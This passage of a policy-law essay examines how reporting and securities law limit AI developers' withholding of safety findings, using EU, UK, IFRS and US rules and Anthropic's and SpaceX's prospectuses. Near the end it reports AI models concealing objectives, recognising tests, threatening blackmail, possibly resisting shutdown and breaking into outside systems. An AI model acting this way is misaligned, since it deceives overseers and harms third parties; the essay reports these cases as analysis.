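The case supports using review to decide whether methods and other details can be withheld, while the developer publishes the finding itself. A reviewer can confirm that a secret prompt is dangerous, or that a hidden estimate doesn't change the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside four companies, includes a statement of the second kind, that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A law could require every reviewer to sign such a statement. But only the hospital group can decide whether one failure in twenty is acceptable for its own purposes.

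### Cost, delay, expertise and capture

Reviewing a whole risk report is a lot of work. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the one on Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewing only the redactions should be much less work, because that report had five and few companies are large enough to fall under these laws. A regulator could also pick reports at random for a full check. Navaie recommends random checks as one safeguard against researchers who only pretend to follow the rules.

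Delay is a harder problem. METR began its first official review on August 20, 2025 and published it on October 28, long after customers had started using the models. Its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report came out on October 20 and November 5, according to METR's list. If the developer must wait for approval before it publishes anything, the public gets nothing at release, when the hospital group is choosing a supplier. The developer should therefore publish on time with its redactions marked, and correct the document if the reviewer rejects any of them. A penalty for unjustified redactions would discourage the developer from using the delay to close a few sales.

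Each outside reviewer also gives secrets another way to leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading the most valuable passages on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows.

Few people have all the expertise needed to review withholding decisions. Lawyers in an attorney general's office can judge whether something is a trade secret but may not know whether a competitor could rebuild a filter from one paragraph, and AI testers have the opposite problem. A small panel that includes both would do better, and a government testing institute could lend the technical staff.

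The most serious objection is capture, since a reviewer that offends a developer may not be invited back. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result, but an assessor can still want the next contract. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, so reviewers that depend on access don't always give favorable reviews. METR has also accepted nearly every redaction it reviewed. It may have been lenient, or Anthropic may have redacted carefully because it knew someone would check, and a handful of voluntary reviews aren't enough to show which.

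The usual remedy is to stop the developer from choosing its own reviewer. A regulator could assign one from an approved list and collect the fee from the developer. Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, proposed related measures. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, and SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers.

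The reviewer also needs a right to publish. Anthropic checked METR's first review before publication under a confidentiality agreement and changed nothing. When OpenAI checked an earlier METR report, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of OpenAI's assurances were cut. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the cuts didn't affect the conclusions, and that such checks were reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A review required by law would be formal oversight, so the developer should be able to object only to specific confidential passages, within a fixed time, and someone else should decide whether each objection is valid.

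## How company reporting law limits the serious-prejudice exemption

A reviewer who has to accept or reject a secrecy claim needs a standard. For years, company reporting law has used the serious-prejudice test to decide what a company may leave out of its annual report. Several conditions apply to the test, and in 2026 European legislators dropped some of them and added others. Annual reports seldom contain anything like the imaginary developer's one-in-twenty failure rate, so these rules are useful mainly as a model for an AI law.

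### The European exemption before 2026

The EU's Accounting Directive requires large companies to report on sustainability, which includes how their business affects people and the environment. Article 19a covers single companies and Article 29a covers groups. Before 2026, both articles left each member state to decide whether to allow omissions. In a country that did, a company could leave something out only if:

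- the information related to "impending developments or matters in the course of negotiation"
- the case was exceptional
- the members of the company's boards held a "duly justified opinion", for which they were collectively responsible, that disclosure would seriously prejudice its commercial position
- readers could still get a fair and balanced understanding of the company's development, performance and position, and of the impact of its activity

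A completed safety test doesn't fit easily under "impending developments", because the developer already has the result. Nor does it fit easily under information relating to a negotiation, even if the developer is in the middle of negotiating with the hospital group. That phrase more naturally means the price on offer, or the fact that the two sides are talking. If it meant every fact that might put the customer off, a company could hide any defect for as long as it was negotiating with a buyer.

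The developer has a better claim to the exemption for its plans. If it intends to replace its filters in March, the replacement is an impending development. It could leave the plan out of its report, but it would still have to say that the present filters fail.

The result isn't exceptional either, because testers can usually find some way past a model's safeguards. If a failure rate justified an omission, nearly every developer could make one.

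The board could meet the requirement for a justified opinion, but its members would have to discuss the result and share the blame if their reasons were bad. SB 53 doesn't say who inside a company must approve a redaction, so a lawyer or a product manager could do it.

Serious prejudice would be the easiest requirement for the developer to meet. "Commercial position" covers harm from how people react to a disclosure as well as harm from competitors copying what it reveals, so lost customers count if the company loses enough of them. Losing one hospital contract might not be enough for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, but a general loss of confidence in the model would be.

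Even then, the developer would have to show that readers still had a fair and balanced understanding. A reader who learns that the model refuses nearly all requests for help with a pathogen, but not that testers got past its refusals one time in twenty, doesn't have a balanced understanding of its impact. So the old exemption helped the developer very little, even though it covered reaction harm.

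### The British version

The UK's Companies Act 2006 contains two exemptions of this kind. Section 414C governs the strategic report, in which directors review the business and describe its principal risks. They needn't disclose impending developments or matters under negotiation if they believe disclosure would seriously prejudice the company's interests. Section 414CB governs a statement on environmental, social and similar matters that certain large companies must add. Its exemption is nearly the same, but it refers to the company's commercial interests and doesn't apply if omitting the information would prevent a fair and balanced understanding of the company and its impact.

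British directors need only hold the opinion, and neither section requires them to justify it. A court would probably ask whether they held it honestly and with some basis, which is easier to show than that they were right. But a director commits an offence if they knowingly or recklessly let the board approve a strategic report that breaks the rules, without taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

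The one-in-twenty result would not qualify for the exemption under either section because, as under the old European text, it is neither impending nor under negotiation. Without that limit, section 414C would favour the developer. The directors could honestly believe that disclosing bad news would hurt the company, and the exemption itself has no fair-and-balanced condition. Anyone challenging the omission would have to rely on the separate rule that a strategic report must contain a fair review of the business.

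### What Omnibus I changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), usually called Omnibus I, amended the Accounting Directive in February 2026. Its main purpose was to reduce the burden of sustainability reporting, and it limited the duty to report to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. The preamble says companies should be able to omit commercially prejudicial information, under conditions that keep such omissions exceptional and protect the reports' readers. It says they should also be able to omit trade secrets, classified information, and information they must protect for other legal reasons or to preserve privacy and security.

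The detailed conditions are in the revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards, an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). The Commission adopted the regulation on July 3, 2026, and Parliament and the Council raised no objection before their scrutiny period ended on September 4, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on September 21 as number 2026/1563, according to Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/1563* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. Under its terms, it enters into force on November 10, four months and one week after adoption. Companies must use the standards for financial years that begin in 2027 or later, and may use them for 2026.

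The final text of the exemption is in paragraph 100 of EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026). (EFRAG advises the Commission on reporting standards.) "In exceptional cases", a company may omit information if disclosing it would be "seriously prejudicial to the commercial position of the undertaking". It must meet four conditions:

1. The omission "does not prevent a fair and balanced understanding" of the company's development, performance and position, "or of its material risks or impacts".
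2. The company has concluded that no other form of disclosure, "such as at an aggregated level", would satisfy the requirement without serious prejudice.
3. For each datapoint it omits, meaning each item the standards ask for, the company "discloses the fact that it has used this exemption".
4. The company "reassesses at each reporting date" whether it may still omit the information.

Paragraph 100 doesn't restrict the exemption to impending developments and negotiations, so a completed safety test can now qualify. It also doesn't require a separate board opinion, though board members are still collectively responsible for the whole report. But the company must notify readers of each omission and reconsider it every year, neither of which the old articles required.

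The standards also bar companies from justifying an omission with the common complaint that competitors based outside the EU don't have to report the same information.

### The one-in-twenty result under the new text

The condition about aggregation works well when the harm would come from competitors copying the company, because the company can often publish a total and withhold the details. When the harm would come from bad news, however, the condition becomes easier to meet as the result gets worse. Any version of the failure rate that gave the hospital group the information it needed would also endanger the contract, so the developer could truthfully say that no harmless version exists.

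The fair-and-balanced condition is therefore the main limit on the exemption, and the new text improves it by naming material risks and impacts. The developer would have trouble arguing that readers understand its model's risks without knowing how often the safeguards fail.

The developer could try to avoid that condition by calling the result a trade secret. A company that uses the trade-secret ground has to disclose and reassess each omission, but it doesn't have to preserve a fair and balanced understanding or look for an aggregated figure. The ground covers intellectual property, know-how, technological information and the results of innovation, provided that the information meets the definition in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. The design of a filter clearly fits, but a count of its failures is at best a kind of technological information and has little value to a competitor. Still,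 under the directive's preamble, information counts as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, so the developer could argue that the count qualifies.

Two general rules make this route a little less attractive. EFRAG's text requires a company to make "every reasonable effort" to keep the rest of the disclosure relevant. A company that uses any of the omission grounds must also explain enough for readers to understand how the omission limits the disclosure. An AI law that copied paragraph 100 should also apply the fair-and-balanced condition to trade secrets, because otherwise developers will relabel their bad results as trade secrets.

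The notice requirement could also cover the vague summaries that fall outside California's redaction clause. European reporting standards list the datapoints a company must report, so a company that omits one has to say so in the notice. If an AI law required a figure for the rate at which testers got past the safeguards, the developer would have to publish the figure or say that it was withholding it, and could no longer replace it with "effective against the great majority of attempts".

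A company can still avoid the notice by deciding that a datapoint isn't material. Under the revised standards it must then leave the item out, and paragraph 100 doesn't require it to note the omission. Information is material if omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors or of other readers, such as business partners and civil society groups. The hospital group is a business partner and would certainly want the failure rate, but the developer is the first to judge whether it is material.

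Omnibus I allows omissions only "subject to assurance", which means that an independent practitioner checks them when reviewing the sustainability report. *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS vs EFRAG Technical Advice* (2026), a comparison by the Belgian institute of company auditors (IBR-IRE), says the practitioner's file should record the basis for each omission, the datapoints concerned and the annual reassessment.

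This review is weaker than an audit of the accounts. It gives only "limited" assurance, which involves less testing, and Omnibus I dropped the plan for a stricter standard. The Commission has until July 2027 to adopt common rules for limited assurance. An accountant could probably tell that a developer had withheld its failure rate without recording a reason, but few accountants could judge whether disclosing the rate would help a competitor rebuild the filters.

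### Whether companies could omit figures permanently

In its critique *The EU Commission's revised ESRS*, the public-interest law organisation Frank Bold objects to how the draft standards apply the exemption to "anticipated financial effects". These are the sums a company expects to gain or lose because of matters such as climate change. It says companies could cite concerns about their commercial position to omit the figures permanently, and that those facing the greatest risks would benefit most.

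Companies face the same incentive as the imaginary developer. A company that expects to write off half its factories has a much better claim to serious prejudice than one that expects to write off none.

A company has to reassess the omission at each reporting date, and it can't use the exemption at all if the omission would prevent readers from getting a fair and balanced understanding of its material risks. But the text doesn't limit how long an omission can last. A company could reach the same conclusion every year, and disclosing a large expected loss will often stay commercially harmful until the loss happens.

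Frank Bold also relies on the European Banking Authority, which warned against "permanent unavailability" of quantitative data. That warning concerned a different relief, for companies that can't get reliable data without undue cost. The financial supervisors wanted that relief to expire after the 2029 financial year. Their reasoning arguably applies more strongly to commercial prejudice, because a company that withholds a figure for commercial reasons already has it and doesn't need time to obtain it.

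The Commission said it changed EFRAG's advice to keep the standards proportionate and help companies apply them correctly. It also noted that the new omission rules came from Omnibus I, which Parliament and the Council had already passed. This fairly answers part of the objection, because the Commission couldn't repeal a directive through a reporting standard, but it doesn't explain why the Commission specified that the exemption covers anticipated financial effects. According to IBR-IRE, EFRAG had proposed a narrower exemption for commercial prejudice, which depended on what each member state chose to allow.

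The Commission kept the provision in the final text. Gregor (2026), in *Europe just simplified sustainability reporting*, gives it credit for also keeping the duty to quantify these effects, although a phase-in delays that duty until 2030. Gregor, who worked on the standards as a member of EFRAG's reporting board, thinks companies that apply them in good faith will produce better reports than before, but he worries about those that don't.

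An AI law could deal with the problem by giving each omission an expiry date. To renew an omission, the developer would have to give new reasons, or evidence that the old ones still held, and somebody else would decide whether to grant the renewal.

### Risks and opportunities in IFRS S1

The International Sustainability Standards Board writes reporting standards that countries can adopt for their own companies. Its general standard, IFRS S1, takes a stricter approach to commercial secrecy. Under paragraphs B34 to B37, a company may omit information about a sustainability-related opportunity, even material information, if:

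- the information isn't already public
- disclosing it could reasonably be expected to seriously prejudice the economic benefits of pursuing the opportunity
- the company can't solve the problem by disclosing it in another form, such as an aggregated figure

For each item it omits, the company has to disclose that it has used the exemption and reassess the omission at each reporting date. It may not use the exemption to withhold information about a risk or to justify broad non-disclosure.

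The revised European standards have the same conditions as IFRS S1 on aggregation, notice and reassessment, in very similar words, but they don't ban withholding information about risks. Under IFRS S1, the imaginary developer couldn't omit its safeguards' failure rate because of commercial harm, since that rate is information about a risk, but under the European standards it could at least argue about fairness and balance.

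Copying harm comes mostly from disclosing opportunities, and reaction harm mostly from disclosing risks. A plan to enter a new market is worth less once competitors copy it. Disclosing a risk rarely causes that kind of harm. A company usually wants to keep a risk quiet because customers and investors haven't yet taken it into account.

Some findings reveal both a risk and an opportunity. A model that can run a chemistry laboratory for a week without help is a commercial opportunity, but it is also a danger if the chemistry is toxic. A company might describe the whole finding as an opportunity and withhold it. The ban on withholding risks should prevent this, but a legislator who copies it would do well to state explicitly that if a finding shows a capacity for serious harm, the developer must publish that part, whatever else the finding shows. The developer could still withhold its commercial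 plans, such as which laboratories it hopes to sell to.

The condition that the withheld information isn't already public would also be useful for AI. Once a user has posted a working attack on a model, the developer has much less reason to withhold its own finding that this kind of attack works.

### Delayed disclosure under the Market Abuse Regulation

European securities law has an exemption that allows a company to postpone disclosure but not to avoid it. The Market Abuse Regulation requires companies with traded securities to publish inside information as soon as possible. This is precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the price of the securities. Under Article 17(4), a company may delay publication on its own responsibility if:

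- immediate disclosure would be likely to prejudice its legitimate interests
- the information doesn't contrast with its latest public announcement or other communication on the same matter
- it can keep the information confidential

Since June 2026, a company can delay disclosure only if the withheld information doesn't contradict its earlier announcements. Before then, the company had to show that the delay was unlikely to mislead the public. The new condition is easier to check, because a regulator can compare the information with the announcements. It is also narrower, because it doesn't restrict a company that has never announced anything about the subject.

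If the secret leaks, the company must publish as soon as possible. After publication, it must tell the financial regulator about the delay and explain in writing how it met the conditions, although member states may choose to require the explanation only on request. The regulation sets no maximum number of days for an ordinary delay, but the company must publish once a condition fails.

Banks face closer supervision when they want to delay news that could threaten the financial system. They need the regulator's consent first, and the regulator must check at least once a week that the delay is still justified. If the regulator refuses consent, the bank must publish immediately.

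This stricter procedure is very well suited to flaws that a developer can repair, such as a single prompt, discovered by testers, that defeats all of the developer's filters. Publishing the prompt immediately would help attackers, while a permanent exemption would give the developer less reason to repair the filters. A regulator could allow secrecy while the developer works on a repair, check its progress, and require publication afterwards.

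However, Article 17(4) would work badly for the failure rate. Guidelines from the EU's securities regulator have treated negotiations as a legitimate reason to delay disclosure if publicity would probably jeopardise the outcome. The guidelines were meant for mergers and similar deals, but the developer could make the same argument about the hospital contract, sign it, and publish the failure rate the next day. An AI law that borrows the rule should therefore not count a customer's likely reaction as a legitimate interest.

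Under the June 2026 amendments, companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a long process, only its final event. That makes sense for a merger that may collapse. But under the same rule, an AI developer could describe every round of testing as an intermediate step towards a release decision, then publish only the decision and not the test results. An AI law should therefore treat each completed test as a separate event.

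### Which limits an AI law could use

A company's annual report is mainly for its investors, who sometimes benefit from secrecy. Shareholders lose money if a competitor copies a valuable process, so a sensible shareholder might agree in advance to leave the process out of the report. The argument is weaker for bad news, even for investors, because someone who buys shares without knowing about a failure will lose money when the failure becomes public.

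Most readers of an AI safety report have no share in the developer's profits. The hospital group and the possible victims of a pathogen gain nothing if the developer keeps the contract. A rule that balances serious prejudice against the reader's need for information makes sense when the reader also bears the prejudice. For other readers, the commercial side of the balance needs a different justification, such as preserving the incentive to develop good tests, which covers only harm from copying.

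The separate limits vary in how much they depend on investors.

| Limit | Does it depend on investors? | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Only impending matters qualify | No | A statement that a completed test is never impending |
| A fair and balanced understanding must remain | Largely, because most of the wording concerns the company's performance | The same condition applied to each model's dangers and safeguards |
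| The company gives notice of each missing item | No | A fixed list of results to report |
| The company reassesses each omission | Partly, because the timing follows the annual accounts | Reassessment after a repair, a leak or a new version of the model |
| No exemption for risks | Partly, because IFRS S1 covers only risks that could affect the company's prospects | A definition that includes harm to anyone |
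| No delay if the company has said something different | No | The same rule for marketing claims and system cards |
| Less disclosure by foreign competitors is no excuse | No | The same rule for competitors in other states and countries |

Applying the fair-and-balanced condition to each model matters most for the largest companies. A firm that earns nearly all its money from advertising could leave out a terrible result for one AI model and still describe its own performance and position fairly. The European reference to material risks and impacts helps, but the company decides which of those are material. If the condition applied to each model, the company could not justify the omission by arguing that the result is immaterial to the company as a whole.

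The board's collective responsibility is harder to transfer to an AI statute. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, and they may sincerely conclude that silence is best for it. Making them responsible for that opinion ensures that they consider the company's interests, which isn't the problem. An AI statute could instead require a named senior officer to certify that no omission makes the model appear safer than the full results show, with a personal penalty for a false certificate. The imaginary developer's officer would struggle to certify a report that gave the refusal rate but left out the one attempt in twenty.

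## What securities law requires when a safety finding is material

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about serious threats to its business. Since June 2026, two companies that build large AI models have become subject to this requirement in the United States. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. A company that must disclose a material fact to American investors can't withhold it because publication would be bad for business, so this law has nothing like the serious-prejudice test. But companies often have no duty to disclose a material fact in the first place.

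### When a company has to speak

American law doesn't require a listed company to disclose every material fact. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists what prospectuses and regular reports must contain. Item 105 of its Regulation S-K requires companies to describe the material factors that make an investment risky. Item 303 requires them to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their finances. A bad safety test result could fall under either item, though neither mentions safety tests.

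The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids a company to leave out a material fact if the omission would make its statements misleading to investors. Lawyers call such a misleading statement a half-truth.

The Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and in 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel that threatened demand for it. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its reports. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by about 41 per cent. An investor sued, arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court held unanimously that private investors can't sue under the half-truth part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if an SEC rule required the disclosure. In the Court's example,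 a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert has told a half-truth.

Suppose the imaginary developer is publicly traded. If its quarterly report doesn't mention its safeguards, investors probably can't sue over the undisclosed one-in-twenty failure rate, though the SEC could still act if Item 303 required disclosure. If the report says the safeguards are "effective against the great majority of attempts", investors can argue that this statement is misleading without the failure rate.

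This rule gives companies a reason to say little, but the state AI laws set a minimum for what a developer must disclose. Investors may rely on a summary that California requires the developer to publish. If the summary was misleading and the share price fell when the truth came out, investors could seek far more than California's $1 million maximum penalty, though they would have to prove that the developer misled them knowingly or recklessly. The hospital group couldn't sue under securities law because it bought a service, not shares.

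The duty to disclose is strictest when a company first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, leaves out a material fact that the rules required it to include. They don't have to prove intent to deceive.

### What counts as material

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had told shareholders before they voted to sell its assets. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a lower court's test, which asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important, because it feared that companies would bury shareholders in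 trivia.

Most safety findings concern something that may never happen. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude for the company. Basic had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold before the merger was announced missed out on the higher price. The Court rejected the argument that talks become material only once the companies have agreed on the main terms. A merger matters so much to a small company that even a fairly unlikely one can be material.

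Suppose the one-in-twenty result implies a 3 per cent chance that someone will use the developer's model in an attack, and that such an attack would cost the developer $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss is 0.03 × $20 billion, or $600 million, and its importance depends on the size of the company.

| Value of the company | Expected loss as a share of value | Loss if the attack happens |
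|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 2% | 67% |
| $300 billion | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| $1.5 trillion | 0.04% | 1.3% |

The finding is almost certainly material to the smallest company, since few investors would ignore a 3 per cent chance of losing two-thirds of their money. The largest company could plausibly argue that it isn't material, although the danger to the public is the same.

The calculation must also account for what investors already know. If they had assumed a 1 per cent chance, the finding raises the probability by 2 percentage points and the expected loss by $400 million. If they had already assumed 3 per cent, it adds nothing. The developer would say that its result merely confirms what investors already know, that people sometimes trick AI models. Whether that is right depends on how often investors expected such attempts to succeed, such as one time in twenty or one in ten thousand.

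In *Basic*, the company's defenders had also argued that merger talks need secrecy to succeed. The Court replied that the need for secrecy has no bearing on whether a fact is material. If the imaginary developer argues for secrecy by claiming that publishing its failure rate would drive away many of its customers, it has more or less conceded that the rate would matter to investors.

### Worrying but inconclusive results

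AI tests are often too small to be conclusive, so a developer may say it has nothing to disclose until it is sure. A maker of cold remedies tried a similar defence in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011).

Matrixx got about 70 per cent of its sales from Zicam, a zinc treatment that people sprayed or dabbed into their noses. From 1999, doctors and researchers told the company about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using it. When researchers prepared to present about ten such cases at a medical conference in 2003, Matrixx refused to let them use the product's name. Meanwhile, the company told investors to expect strong growth. After reporters learned of the problem in early 2004, Matrixx called the suggestion that Zicam caused loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading". Its shares fell sharply when a television programme covered the story.

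Matrixx argued that the complaints couldn't be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Some people lose their sense of smell without taking Zicam, often because of the colds it was supposed to treat.

The Court unanimously rejected the argument that reports of harm must be statistically significant to be material. Doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, because waiting for more cases can mean more injuries. If they act on it, a reasonable investor may care about it too. However, complaints aren't material just because they exist, since every popular drug attracts some. Courts have to consider the reports' source, content and context. The Zicam reports came from medical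 researchers, pointed to a plausible biological cause and threatened the company's main product. The justices were deciding only whether the investors could pursue their lawsuit, so they didn't find that Zicam caused the injuries or that Matrixx had committed fraud.

An AI developer might ask 40 people with no biology training to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Six of the 20 who use the model succeed, as do two of the 20 who use only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 24 per cent of the time, so the result is inconclusive and well short of statistical significance.

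After *Matrixx*, a developer can't dismiss a safety finding as immaterial just because it isn't statistically significant. Investors would want to know whether the developer's safety staff took the result seriously. If the staff delayed the release, ordered a larger test or strengthened the filters, the developer acted without waiting for statistical significance, as drug regulators do, and would struggle to argue that no reasonable investor would care. The result matters less if earlier and larger tests found no effect, or if the model earns the company almost nothing.

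Even if the result is material, the developer needn't disclose it unless an SEC rule requires disclosure or the result makes something the developer has said misleading. The court noted in *Matrixx* that companies can control what they have to disclose by controlling what they say. Matrixx lost partly because it had spoken so confidently. The AI developer would run the same risk if it announced that its testing had found "no evidence" of help to novices, because many readers would take that to mean the testers had seen nothing worrying.

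### Redacted contracts

Companies have to file their most important contracts with the SEC as public exhibits. Under Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, a company may redact a term if it is not material and is the type of information the company treats as private or confidential. A company therefore cannot redact a material term, even if it is commercially sensitive.

Suppose a cloud company provides a third of an AI developer's revenue and may cancel its contract if testers get past the model's safeguards in more than 5 per cent of attempts. The current rate is right at that limit. The developer may treat this clause as highly confidential, but it can't redact the clause when it files the contract publicly, because investors would care about it. It could probably redact the name of the engineer who receives the test reports.

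The company can redact without permission, but it must mark each gap with brackets and state at the top of the exhibit that it has left something out. SEC staff can then ask for the full text and the company's reasons for thinking the missing term is immaterial, and can make it file a corrected version. California's redaction clause doesn't provide for this kind of review.

The SEC's rule doesn't cover most safety findings. Test results aren't contracts, and companies generally don't have to file ordinary sales contracts, so the hospital contract would stay private. An AI law could still borrow the rule's materiality condition by letting companies redact a passage only if it wouldn't change a reasonable reader's view of the model's dangers.

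### Delayed reports of cyber incidents

Since 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, and must report it within four business days of deciding that it is.

A company may wait longer only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. Lost sales and a damaged reputation are not grounds for delay. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by up to another 60. Any further delay requires an order from the SEC.

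The company also doesn't have to publish technical details that would interfere with its repairs. It can report that attackers got in and how the breach affected the business without describing the vulnerability they used. A developer that learns of a new attack on its filters could do the same.

Most safety findings don't qualify as cyber incidents, because the rule covers only unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. The theft of a model's weights would count, but a test in which the developer's own staff defeated the model's filters would not. A model that broke into somebody else's network might not count either, unless it also endangered the developer's systems.

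### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

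Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. SpaceX's risk factors fill 38 of more than 250 pages. Wang and Soni of Reuters counted only the main body of the Anthropic prospectus they reviewed, where risk factors take up about 80 of 261 pages. Anthropic wrote more about risk than SpaceX did, but page counts don't measure whether it told investors anything specific.

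Most of the passages that journalists picked out are general warnings that a company could write without having run any tests. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that people could use its models to develop weapons, and that the models might develop faster than its safety measures.

A few passages come closer to findings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Wang and Soni, models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". These admissions help investors judge how far to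 trust Anthropic's other assurances. But the published extracts don't include a failure rate, a test score or the name of the model that did worst.

Critics disagree about whether the warnings are candid. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, who says Anthropic is asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while acknowledging that its capabilities could outpace safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary business problems and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, since a company can describe a catastrophe in alarming terms and say little about how likely it is.

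Anthropic is more specific in the risk reports it writes for its own safety policy. In its report on the model Mythos Preview, it disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes and called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

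Investors can read these reports online, so the information in them is already part of the total mix, and repeating it in the prospectus would add little. Investors haven't seen the redacted passages, though. METR accepted nearly every redaction it reviewed, but it was judging whether readers could understand the safety case, not whether the redacted information would matter to shareholders. A passage that Anthropic may properly redact from a risk report could still contain a material fact whose omission makes the prospectus misleading. A state law that permits redaction in a transparency report wouldn't excuse the omission.

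The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC hasn't "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. SEC staff send companies written questions about their drafts, and could have asked Anthropic for more detail about its tests. The commission normally publishes this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, so any letters about Anthropic's filing would appear in mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

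### When "could" is misleading

Risk factors mostly describe future events, so companies write them with words such as "could" and "may", which can mislead if the event has already happened. In November 2003, for example, Matrixx warned investors that product-liability claims could hurt the company, without mentioning that two customers had already sued over their loss of smell.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced a case much like the imaginary developer's. In 2018, Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside software developers for about three years. It found no evidence of misuse. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would draw regulators' attention and harm the company's reputation, and Google kept quiet. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors, which included possible privacy and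 security failures, had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let investors sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Like Google, the imaginary developer found a weakness itself, knows of no attacker who has used it, and would prefer that its customers not hear about it. If its prospectus warns that "our safeguards may fail", investors could say that the safeguards had already failed one time in twenty.

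The developer could reasonably answer that its testers were trying to make the filters fail, and that investors would take the warning to be about real attackers, who so far haven't succeeded. Courts also disagree about how much a warning about the future implies about the past. The Ninth Circuit again sided with investors in 2023, in a case about Facebook's warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data, when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling, so the Ninth Circuit's view still applies in California, where many AI companies are based.

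Anthropic properly disclosed one past event in its S-1. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing describes a September 2025 incident in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 targets and got into a few of them. An investor who reads the warning about cyberattacks therefore knows that such an attack has already occurred.

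Other warnings sound more hypothetical than they should. Anthropic says its models could resist being shut down or engage in behaviour resembling blackmail. Claude had already threatened blackmail in a test, but Anthropic published that result in a system card, so the wording probably misled nobody. According to CBS News, Anthropic also warns in the filing that models could gain access to third parties' systems against a user's intentions. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Those break-ins were public too, but an investor who reads only "could" may think none has happened. A short reference to the incident beside the warning would fix this.

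NDTV Profit reports another warning that Anthropic's safeguards may be "inadvertently disabled". The Next Web had reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its biological-weapon filters off. If that was an accident, the prospectus should mention it near the warning.

SpaceX faces the same question. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX warned in its filing that Grok's ability to create "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" might cause a backlash from users or advertisers. Before the filing, in January 2026, users had got Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent, and regulators in several countries had opened investigations. The word "potential" does little harm if SpaceX described those investigations elsewhere in the prospectus, but otherwise it presents something that had already happened as only a possibility.

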